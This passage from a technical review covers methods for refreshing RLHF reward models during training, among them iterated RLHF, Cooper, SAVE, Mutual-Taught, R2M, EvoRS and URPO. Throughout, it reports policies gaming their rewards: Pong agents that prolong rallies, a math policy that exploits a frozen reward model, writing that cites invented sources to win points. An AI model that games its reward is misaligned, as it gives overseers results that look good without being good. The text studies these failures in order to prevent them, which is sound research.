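$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

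This is the DPO loss with the expert's answer as the preferred one and the policy's own as the rejected one. A related method, TextGAIL, trains a separate network to distinguish expert answers from the policy's and uses its output as the reward.

These methods keep the reward up to date without new labels, but they aim only to match the demonstrations. Once the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the experts', no signal remains for further improvement. Any consistent difference between the experts' answers and the policy's can also become part of the reward. If the experts write longer answers, the learned reward will favour length until the two match, whether or not the extra text is useful. Demonstrations also usually cost more than comparisons.

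### Biased labels survive reweighting

All the methods that learn from comparisons or ratings treat the labels as correct. Suppose annotators in the three-length example add 0.6 to their rating for each unit of length. The ratings become 0.6, 2.2 and 1.8, and every fitted slope rises by 0.6. After correct reweighting for the later policy, the slope is $-0.36+0.6=+0.24$, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers even though the true reward falls with length among its current answers. A more flexible reward model would fit the three ratings perfectly and still score long answers well above short ones, which are equally bad.

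Reweighting can't remove the annotators' bias from the labels, because their probability of choosing one answer over another cancels out of the weight. The same cancellation is what makes reweighting easy. Subtracting 0.6 per unit of length before the refit would restore the slope of −0.36, but as with corrections to a finished reward model, someone would first have to know how much of the annotators' preference for length is undeserved.

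## What happens when the reward model is retrained on fresh labels as the policy changes?

Reweighting changes how much each old label counts, but it adds no information about answers that only the current policy produces. A more direct remedy is to label those answers and retrain the reward model on them. The labels may come from people, from a gold reward model standing in for people, or from a program that checks answers against an answer key. A retrained reward model has usually been trained on more labels as well as newer ones, so either the quantity or the recency of the labels could explain an improvement.

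In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons between short video clips of the agents' behaviour. They collected comparisons throughout training, and to test whether this mattered, they also trained a version using only comparisons collected at the beginning. In Pong, that version sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

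Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected comparisons of their latest policies' answers and retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week. Their reward models had been unreliable on high-scoring answers, where they had little data, and the improved policies produced more of these answers to compare.

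### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how overoptimisation changes when developers repeat this loop. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on these labels, then trained a policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

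Each round after the first requires three decisions, and they tested several options for each.

| Decision | Options | Best after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the new reward model | The latest 1,000; all so far; 1,000 sampled from all rounds | All so far |
| Which reward models score the policy | The newest; the mean of all; the minimum of all; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference among the 70-million-parameter models |
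| Where the policy starts | The original policy; the previous round's policy; a blend | The original policy |

When the policy started afresh each round, all three ways of choosing comparisons did much better than a single round. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats, while the fourth-round policies still had positive scores at that distance. Keeping every comparison worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

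These results partly separate the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. A reward model trained only on the latest round resisted overoptimisation much better than the first-round model, though both had seen 1,000 comparisons, so newer answers helped even without more labels. More labels also helped, since a reward model trained on all 4,000 comparisons from the four rounds did better than one trained on 1,000 sampled from them. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, so it isn't clear how much of the best scheme's benefit a developer could get by simply labelling more answers at the start.

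Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining their data, especially when the models were small. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their parameters clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum score worked much better and came close to the results from keeping all the data. Each old reward model had been trained on a different policy's answers, and the larger ones may have been more reliable on answers unlike their training data.

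Improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues measured this by comparing the full distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages. The two distributions came closer as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's data, then separated again as the policy moved beyond them. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first. Retraining let the policy move further from its starting point before the proxy failed, but the proxy still eventually failed in each round.

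An overoptimised policy was hard to improve, even with a better reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round's endpoint overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. When the policy started afresh each round, with the same rule for choosing comparisons, scores rose every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of randomness, because long training had made the policy's choices so predictable that it had few alternatives to learn from.

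One compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters. Average scores then rose steadily, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. It keeps the labelled data from earlier rounds but discards all the earlier policy training and limits how far the policy can eventually improve.

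### More from each label

Labels are the main expense when people supply them, so a useful comparison holds their number fixed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy and up to 200,000 simulated human choices. The simulator was a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It sampled each choice from a Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels contained some randomness, as human labels do. The researchers compared four schemes:

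- **Offline** training labels only the original policy's answers, fits the reward model once, and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic** training stops after every 25,600 choices, retrains the reward model and the policy from their original parameters on all the choices so far, and uses the new policy to write the next answers.
- **Online** training makes small updates to the existing reward model and policy after every 64 choices.
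- **Information-directed exploration** adds to online training a rule for deciding which answers to label.

The last scheme needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training with the same number of labels, so a larger dataset can't explain their advantage. Comparing periodic with offline training tests the effect of fresh answers more cleanly than the tenfold reduction in labels does, because the two procedures otherwise differ little. The tenfold reduction also depended on changes to the policy update and on how pairs were selected.

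Earlier online methods had often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small constant, $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. The update to the probability of answer $y$, when paired with $y'$, is proportional to

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $P$ is the reward model's predicted chance that $y$ wins. The algorithm also processes each pair in the reverse order. Without $\epsilon$, the two signals cancel exactly. If $y$ has a 70% chance of winning, for example, they are +0.2 and −0.2. With $\epsilon$, their sum is slightly positive, so on balance training favours answers that the policy has actually produced. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but gave worse policies.

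To choose which answers to label, the scheme adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which makes its own prediction. For every prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. In one example, the policy had to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a choice between them would reveal almost nothing about what the rater considers correct. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

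Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices could be as useful as a billion offline ones. They estimate this thousandfold reduction by extrapolating fitted curves, and the offline curve has to be extrapolated to 5,000 times the largest dataset they tested. As in other experiments with a gold reward model, the simulator both supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so the results don't show whether its preferences were sound.

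### An answer checker that supplies the labels

A program can label new answers to mathematics problems without waiting for a person. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a program, Math-Verify, to update the reward model at every training step. Math-Verify extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But the set contained 549 correct solutions, so its recall was only 63%. It rejected the other correct solutions mostly because it couldn't find or parse their answers.

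The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the reference answer along with the problem and the solution. It can therefore recognise a right answer in an unusual format. Hong and colleagues first trained it on 58,700 solutions from 11 language models. Each step of Cooper then has two stages:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them. The policy update uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which makes a solution more likely if it scores above the average for its problem and less likely if it scores below.
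2. From the same 16 solutions, the algorithm picks one that the checker accepts. An assistant language model rewrites it so that it reaches a wrong answer, and tries again if the checker accepts the result. The reward model then trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

This design relies mainly on the checker's acceptances, which are dependable. Its rejections are much weaker evidence, since 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected on the test set (28%) were right. The instruction to introduce an error makes wrong rejections less likely among the rewritten solutions, but the checker can't rule them out.

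Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and compared Cooper with two alternatives: using the checker itself as the reward, and using the same initial reward model without updates. The table gives the mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. (For Qwen with the fixed reward model, the paper prints a mean of 38.91%, but the five scores average 29.2%.)

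| Hong and colleagues | Before training | Checker as reward | Fixed reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, training went well at first. Around step 120, the average reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, dropped from 58% to below 52%. The policy had learned to give answers that the reward model accepted whether or not they were right. With Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5, and the policy's final accuracy on MATH500 was 58.05%.

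Updating the reward model thus prevented a severe failure, but the gain over using the checker alone was only about half a point for either policy. Where a good checker exists, it provides most of the benefit without a reward model.

The experiment does not show why the updates worked. Ten passes through 10,000 problems could add up to 100,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data, and no baseline gave a fixed reward model the same amount of extra data in advance. The wrong examples were also edited versions of right solutions. If the policy found a wrong answer that the reward model scored highly, that answer would never enter the new data as a wrong example. The updates may have made the reward model better at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones in general, or they may have changed its errors often enough that the policy could not exploit any one of them for long.

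### When fresh labels damage the reward model

New labels can also make the reward model worse. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train a reward model to judge unfinished solutions, using only a checker's verdict on the finished ones. If $\pi_\phi$ is a language model that acts as the reward model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, the score of the first $t$ tokens is

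$$\bar v_\phi(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. Training raises this score at every point of a solution that ends correctly and lowers it at every point of one that ends wrongly. The score is meant to reflect the chance that the current policy will complete the solution correctly.

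That chance depends on the policy. A strong policy may be likely to finish a half-written proof that a weak one has almost no chance of finishing. The correct score for a partial answer therefore changes with the policy, so even a perfect reward model would go out of date. By contrast, a sufficiently flexible reward model that scores complete answers could in principle stay correct as the policy changed.

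A simple attempt to keep training the reward model on the current policy's solutions failed. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward model's accuracy quickly fell to about chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained against a frozen reward model. Gao, Chen and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced labels. The policy gets nearly all its solutions right on easy problems and nearly all wrong on hard ones, so a reward model can predict most of the labels from a problem's difficulty without learning to tell good solutions from bad ones.

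Two corrections use $\mu$, the share of the policy's solutions to a problem that are right. The first weights each right solution by $1-\mu$ and each wrong one by $\mu$. If nine out of ten solutions are right, the nine have a combined weight of $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, and the wrong one also has a weight of 0.9. The second adds $\log(\mu/(1-\mu))$ to the score inside the loss. On an easy problem, the predicted chance of success then starts high, so training concentrates on the unexpected failures.

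Either correction alone stabilised training, and the two together worked best. For a policy with 0.6 billion parameters, mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.4% without the corrections and 16.7% with both. Training on the checker's verdicts alone gave 14.5%. Both versions of the reward model received fresh labels from their own policy, so the difference came from how training used those labels. Using the current policy instead of the original one as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in part of the policy update raised mean accuracy from 15.2% to 16.7%.

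### The same robot data in one stage or two

Research on robots provides a closer test of whether the schedule itself matters. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a reward model to predict from a robot's camera images the probability that the robot would complete its task. The labels record only whether each attempt succeeded. The training target is this outcome for the last moment of an attempt, and the model's own prediction one step later for every earlier moment, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to earlier moments.

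Using this probability directly as a reward would create its own length bias, because every extra step would add a positive amount and a robot could collect more reward by taking longer. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract 1 from the probability, which turns the reward into a penalty that shrinks as success becomes more likely.

The experiments used a real robot arm for two tasks: picking up a carrot from a moving conveyor, and placing one shuttlecock on top of another. The adaptive scheme collected 50 attempts from the initial policy, trained the reward model, and then trained the policy. It then collected another 50 attempts from the improved policy and repeated both training steps. The fixed scheme used the same 100 attempts, but trained the reward model once on all of them and then trained the policy once. Both schemes used the same total amount of training.

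| Successes in 50 trials | Initial policy | Adaptive, after round 1 | Adaptive, after round 2 | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 32 | 35 | 42 | 36 |
| Shuttlecock | 30 | 38 | 43 | 39 |

Both schemes used identical recordings, so more data can't explain the difference. Half of the fixed reward model's data came from the later policy, so a lack of data on that policy's behaviour can't explain it either. But the adaptive scheme also trained the policy in two stages, which might help even with an unchanged reward model. The samples are also small. Over both tasks, the adaptive scheme succeeded 85 times in 100 and the fixed one 75 times, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. Most of the gap came from unfamiliar arrangements of the objects, where the adaptive scheme succeeded 33 times in 45 and the fixed one 25 times. In familiar arrangements, the two schemes were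 nearly equal.

### Revising a rubric during training

Essays and fictional dialogue have no answer key, so developers often ask a language model to grade them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the grading model's parameters unchanged and revises the instructions around it. Its reward system specifies the criteria, how the grader scores each one, and the formula that combines the scores.

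The scoring method can matter as much as the criteria. The researchers had several kinds of grader score the same writing samples, some of which cited invented authorities. Those samples averaged 0.71 from a grader that rated overall quality from 0 to 1, 0.96 from a checklist, and 0.42 from a grader that started from full marks and deducted points for faults. Adding a criterion about evidence to the first grader might therefore have changed little, while adding a deduction would have lowered the reward for inventing sources.

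Every five training steps, a separate language model (GPT-5.4) examines the policy's recent answers and their scores. If it finds a problem, it proposes several changes to the reward system. The algorithm then scores the same stored answers with the old and proposed versions. It adopts a proposal only if the change corrects the faulty scores, leaves sound ones alone, and still distinguishes between different answers to the same prompt. The new information comes from a stronger model's reading of on-policy answers, without any human labels.

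Li, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on writing and role-play. The table shows scores on a benchmark for each task, averaged over three AI judges.

| Reward system during training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Initial version throughout | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Final version throughout | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Criteria revised, scoring method fixed | 56.6 | 61.2 |
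| Whole system revised | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The row for the final version is the most informative. That version contained everything the revisions had accumulated over a full run, but it did hardly better than the initial one when the researchers used it from the first step. So extra information about what makes a good answer can't explain the gain by itself. The timing of the changes also mattered, as one would expect if the best reward system depends on the current policy. The final version may also have lost rules that were useful early on, or been tuned to faults that a beginning policy doesn't yet have.

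The effect was large for role-play and small for writing, where the fixed final version and the revised system differed by only 0.7 points. A separate audit checked for known patterns of reward hacking, using categories hidden from the model that designed the revisions. In writing, these patterns appeared in 7.7% of answers before training and 6.5% after training with revisions. The rate rose to between 10.1% and 14.7% with four other rubric methods, two of which also adapted their criteria to the policy's answers. In a second role-play experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 64.5 to 66.4 with revisions but fell to 62.0 with a fixed set of criteria for each prompt.

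### What fresh labels cost

The online scheme of Asghari and colleagues updates the models after every 64 choices, or 3,125 times in a run of 200,000 choices. Simulated raters answer immediately, but with human raters, training would have to pause for each batch or continue with a slightly outdated reward model. Periodic training collects labels only about eight times over the same run, but it trains a new reward model and policy from scratch each time. The schemes that save the most labels therefore require the closest coordination between labelling and training.

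The online method generates more answers per label than offline training, but it can generate fewer in total because it needs fewer labels. It generates about 32 answers for every label, 16 for the prompt being labeled and 16 for another prompt used only to update the policy. Offline training generates about four, two to label and two to update the policy. Reaching the same win rate would therefore take about 640,000 answers online, with 20,000 labels, and 800,000 offline, with 200,000 labels. The online methods also have to score all these answers, and information-directed exploration has to train its 100 additional networks.

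Keeping old data also takes more compute each round. In the best scheme of Wolf and colleagues, the reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons in the first round and 4,000 in the fourth. The total over four rounds was 10,000, compared with 4,000 if each round had used only its own comparisons. Reward models often take less compute to train than policies, so the extra training may be minor beside the 6,000 steps of policy training that each restart repeats.

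An answer checker can produce labels with almost no effort, but Cooper also has to run an assistant model to write wrong solutions and train the reward model at every step. Hong and colleagues list this overhead among the method's limitations. Developers who train policies on open-ended answers have no such checker, so every refresh requires new judgements from people or from another model.

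## Can the reward model and policy improve each other without new labels?

Cooper could update its reward model at every step because an answer checker supplied new labels. For open-ended answers, several research groups have looked for labels inside the training loop, where the reward model already scores every answer the policy writes. Those scores can serve as labels, but a reward model trained on its own scores may only reinforce its mistakes.

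### What can a reward model learn from its own scores?

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. One language model writes several answers to a prompt, then grades them when given a second prompt. DPO trains the model on the answers it preferred and rejected, and the improved model writes and grades the next batch. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method needs a model that judges well from the start or has trained on examples of judging. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model's judging can fall behind its writing, after which progress stalls.

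A later version, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model grade its own judgements. Shi and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B, after initial training on judgements written by GPT-4o. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 37.5%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a separate, frozen reward model.

The main objection to such schemes is circularity. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots. Suppose, for example, that two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.5 higher because of its length. Raters who judged quality alone would choose each answer half the time, and training on their choices would shrink the gap to zero. But if the reward model supplies the label, the longer answer wins every time. Each update then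 widens the gap $g$ in proportion to $1-\sigma(g)$, which is 0.38 at first and never reaches zero.

Drawing the label at random, with the reward model's own probability $\sigma(g)$ that the longer answer wins, would avoid this. But the average update would then be

$$\sigma(g)\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)-\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,\sigma(g)=0$$

and the reward model would learn nothing from the pair.

A real reward model shares its parameters across all answers, so training on its own labels could improve it somewhat. If most of those labels are right and the errors are scattered, training on many of them strengthens the features that good answers have in common, and the errors largely cancel. A consistent preference for longer answers doesn't cancel, so self-labelling could raise accuracy and strengthen length bias at the same time.

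### Sorting answers around a predicted average

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose a method called SAVE that selects its self-made labels more carefully. It gives the reward model a second output, the value head, which reads only the prompt and predicts $V(x)$, the average score of the current policy's answers. The correction for prompt-template bias used a similar output to adjust scores, whereas SAVE uses it to label answers. The value head first trains on 16 answers per prompt while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. Each step of joint training then runs as follows:

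1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts $V(x)$ from each score to get the answer's advantage.
2. The algorithm drops ambiguous answers, whose advantage is close to zero.
3. It sorts the rest into good answers ($Y^+$, above the predicted average) and bad ones ($Y^-$, below it), and skips prompts that have only one kind.
4. The reward model trains to separate the two sets, and the value head moves towards the average of the new scores.
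5. The updated reward model scores and filters the same answers again, and the policy trains on the result.

The filter keeps an answer if $\sigma(|a|)\ge\mu$, where $a$ is its advantage. The threshold $\mu$ starts at 0.75, which requires an advantage of about 1.1 in either direction, and falls to 0.5 by the middle of training, when every answer passes. With $r$ for the score, the reward model minimises

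$$-\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y'\in Y^+}e^{r(y')}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y\in Y^-}e^{r(y)}}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers, and the value head predicts 5.4. The last two columns show how strongly the loss pushes each score up or down.

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Push at the first step | Push after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.7 | +2.3 | +0.09 | −0.29 |
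| B | 5.9 | +0.5 | dropped | +0.37 |
| C | 5.0 | −0.4 | dropped | −0.37 |
| D | 3.4 | −2.0 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

At the first step, only A and D pass the filter. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r_A-V)-\log\sigma(V-r_D)$, the same as two Bradley-Terry comparisons with an imaginary answer of average quality. Later, all four answers pass. The first term of the loss is lowest when the good answers have equal scores, so the update now lowers A's score and raises B's. The reward model becomes less confident that A is better than B, but still treats both as better than C and D.

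A simpler scheme would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Wang, Wu and colleagues illustrate its weakness with an example in which the policy gave two correct names for the same film technique, which scored 7.72 and 7.47. The simpler scheme would widen this gap, although neither answer is better. Both scores are above the value head's prediction of 5.38, so SAVE treats both answers as good and doesn't pair them.

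The researchers started from a public reward model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on six benchmarks, using two policies to write the answers.

| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward model | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest answer paired with lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group average instead of the value head | 69.0 | 68.6 |
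| SAVE without the gradual filter | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

Pairing the extremes gained almost nothing, as the circularity objection would predict. SAVE did better, but by small margins. With the Qwen3 policy, it scored 0.8 points higher than the version with a frozen policy, and about two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeBench. Training the policy with a different algorithm, GSPO, gave an average accuracy of 76.5, no higher than with the frozen policy. So the evidence that updating the policy produces better training answers is weak.

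Replacing the value head with the group's own average caused by far the largest loss. Some answers always fall below an average, so even a group of uniformly good answers gets split into good and bad. But the value head is trained to predict that same average, and a perfect prediction would cause nearly the same splits. In the film example, SAVE avoided such a split only because the value head predicted 5.38, more than two points too low for a group whose scores lay between 7.47 and 7.72. Some of the method's success may therefore depend on the value head's predictions being inaccurate.

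Wang, Wu and colleagues also defend the loop in theory. They describe it as a contest in which the policy finds answers that the reward model scores wrongly, and the reward model then learns from them. Their proof assumes that the reward model's training loss rises when its true errors grow. A confidently overrated answer can violate this assumption. If A deserved a score of 4 instead of 7.7, the error would be large. But A would easily pass the filter and add only 0.1 to the loss, and the first step would raise its score further.

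### A better reward model, or simultaneous updating?

Wang, Wu and colleagues also compared policies trained with the original reward model, policies trained jointly with SAVE, and fresh policies trained on the finished SAVE reward model. GPT-4.1 mini judged the policies' answers against those of GPT-5.2.

| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
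| Before training | 15.36% | 50.01% |
| Fixed original reward model | 16.31% | 51.68% |
| Joint training with SAVE | 17.85% | 53.28% |
| Fresh policy, improved reward model | 20.20% | 54.24% |

The fresh policies did best, even though they played no part in training the reward model. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a better reward model, not from updating it alongside the policy. A jointly trained policy spends its early steps learning from a reward model that has barely improved, while a fresh policy learns from the improved one throughout. EvoRS's finished reward system, however, barely helped a fresh policy, perhaps because its revisions targeted one policy's faults. SAVE may improve the reward model more generally.

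The comparison doesn't show that joint training is unnecessary, because joint training produced the improved reward model. It would be useful to also train a policy on the reward model from the frozen-policy version, which was almost as accurate. If that policy did equally well, a developer could improve the reward model first and then run ordinary RLHF. With the Qwen3 policy, joint training took 29 hours instead of 26 and raised peak memory use from 50 to 62 gigabytes.

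### Treating the newer policy's answers as better

Mutual-Taught, a method by Shi and colleagues, labels answers by which policy wrote them. It alternates between two steps. First, the policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on a better and a worse answer. Then the old and new policies both answer a separate set of prompts, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs, with the new policy's answer always marked as the winner.

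This labelling assumes that the update improved the policy. The assumption doesn't have to hold for every pair, only often enough for the errors to average out. The labels can also give the reward model information that its own scores lack. An update draws on many comparisons, so the new policy may write a better answer to a prompt even when the reward model scores that answer slightly lower.

Two safeguards limit the damage when the assumption fails. The algorithm discards a pair if the new answer scores lower than the old one by more than one standard deviation of the old policy's scores. It also saves several versions of the policy during each update, keeps the one that most often beats the old policy, and stops if that version wins less than 60% of the time. Both checks rely on the reward model, so neither is independent of it.

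The experiment started with Llama 3 8B and the FsfairX reward model. The first policy update raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.1% to 38.4%, and the second, which used the updated reward model, raised it to 54.1%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0% over two reward-model updates. The net gain came entirely from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy didn't change on safety, fell by 1.2 points on ordinary chat, and rose by 1.2 points on hard chat.

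The full method mixes old-versus-new pairs with pairs that the original reward model labelled itself, and an ablation tested each type alone. With only the self-labelled pairs, the policy's win rate fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, though the reward model's benchmark accuracy hardly changed. With only the old-versus-new pairs, accuracy fell slightly, and the win rate fell by less than with the self-labelled pairs. Shi and colleagues conclude that self-labelling preserves what the reward model has already learned but cannot correct errors that appear when the policy drifts. Their comparison of filters supports this, since letting the reward model relabel every old-versus-new pair gave slightly higher RewardBench accuracy but a lower win rate.

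The assumption eventually failed in a longer run with smaller batches of prompts. Over four policy updates, the length-controlled win rate went from 34.7% to 41.0%, 44.9% and then 40.3%. The reward model still scored the fourth policy's answers above the third's on 57.7% of prompts. That was below the 60% threshold, so the loop stopped. A 50% threshold would have let it continue, and the reward model would have learned to prefer the worse policy's answers.

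As with SAVE, the updated reward model also helped a policy that had not taken part in joint training. Shi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for one round of DPO, and its length-controlled win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% with the reward model after one update and 46.8% after two.

### Reading the policy's hidden states

SAVE and Mutual-Taught change the labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which also changes what the reward model reads. As the policy processes an answer, its network produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different preference labels had less similar hidden states than pairs with the same label, especially in the later layers. R2M therefore passes the policy's last-layer hidden states to the reward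 model.

A small attention module compares the reward model's final activation $\mathbf{h}$ with the hidden state at each token. It converts the strength of each match into a weight and uses the weights to average information from the hidden states into a new activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. The reward head then scores a mixture of the two:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{mix}} = \omega\,\mathbf{h} + (1-\omega)\,\hat{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad \omega = \max\!\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T},\;\Omega\Big)$$

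Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $\Omega$ is a minimum weight. At first the score depends entirely on the reward model's activation, and the policy's hidden states gain influence as training proceeds.

After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest and trains the attention module and reward head on these pairs. A second term in the loss rewards larger differences between the scores in a group. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so updates take little compute. The reward model still produces the labels, but it does so using the policy's latest hidden states.

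The table compares R2M with simpler changes to the reward model, for policies trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. A judge model measured the win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The summaries are of Reddit posts.

| Huang, Xia and colleagues, RLOO | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate | Pythia 2.8B, win rate on summaries |
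|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| More training on existing preference data | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward head updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without reward-model updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the reward head on its own labels helped a little on chat but lowered performance on summaries by 8.4 points, which is some of the clearest evidence for the circularity objection. Huang, Xia and colleagues attribute the small gain on chat to labels that come from the original reward model, and argue that R2M is different because the hidden states add new information. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat win rate was only 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another.

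The hidden states contain no new human judgements. They are a second network's representation of the same text, which may capture signs of quality that the reward model misses. The main ablations don't include hidden states from a frozen copy of the original policy, so it's unclear whether R2M helps because it tracks the policy's changes or because a second network adds useful information. A theorem in the paper shows that good hidden states reduce an upper bound on the reward model's error, but reducing that bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

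Wang, Wu and colleagues found smaller gains from R2M when they compared it with SAVE. With the Qwen2.5-3B policy, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate from 16.31% to 17.45%, compared with a rise from 22.7% to 25.8% in the original experiments. With Qwen3-4B, the gain was 0.3 points. The two groups used different reward models, judges and opponents, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

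### One model as player and referee

URPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, goes further and merges the reward model into the policy. One language model writes answers as the "player" and scores them as the "referee". It trains on a mixture of maths and programming problems with checkable answers, existing preference data, and open-ended instructions.

Preference data teaches the model to judge. It reads a question with $N$ answers, writes a score for each, and earns a reward equal to Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well two rankings agree:

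$$\tau=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ represents its place in the correct ranking, with higher values for better answers. Suppose the correct order of three answers is A, B, C, and the model scores them 8, 9 and 5. It orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the reward is $(2-1)/3=0.33$. The reward is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

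For an open-ended instruction, the model writes eight answers and then scores them together in one prompt. These scores become the rewards for writing. Self-grading starts only after the first 100 training steps, so that the model can learn to judge first.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 42.24 for standard training with a frozen generative reward model and 36.40 with an ordinary scoring one. Its average on maths benchmarks was 35.66, against 32.66 and 32.08. With Qwen3-8B, it did better than training with the generative reward model on AlpacaEval (39.25 against 36.77) but no better on maths (39.57 against 39.75). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint updating, because URPO's policy also trains on preference data and the baseline policies don't.

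Lu and colleagues then varied the data mixture. The table shows the model's scores as a writer on AlpacaEval 2 and as a judge on RewardBench, where they reported them.

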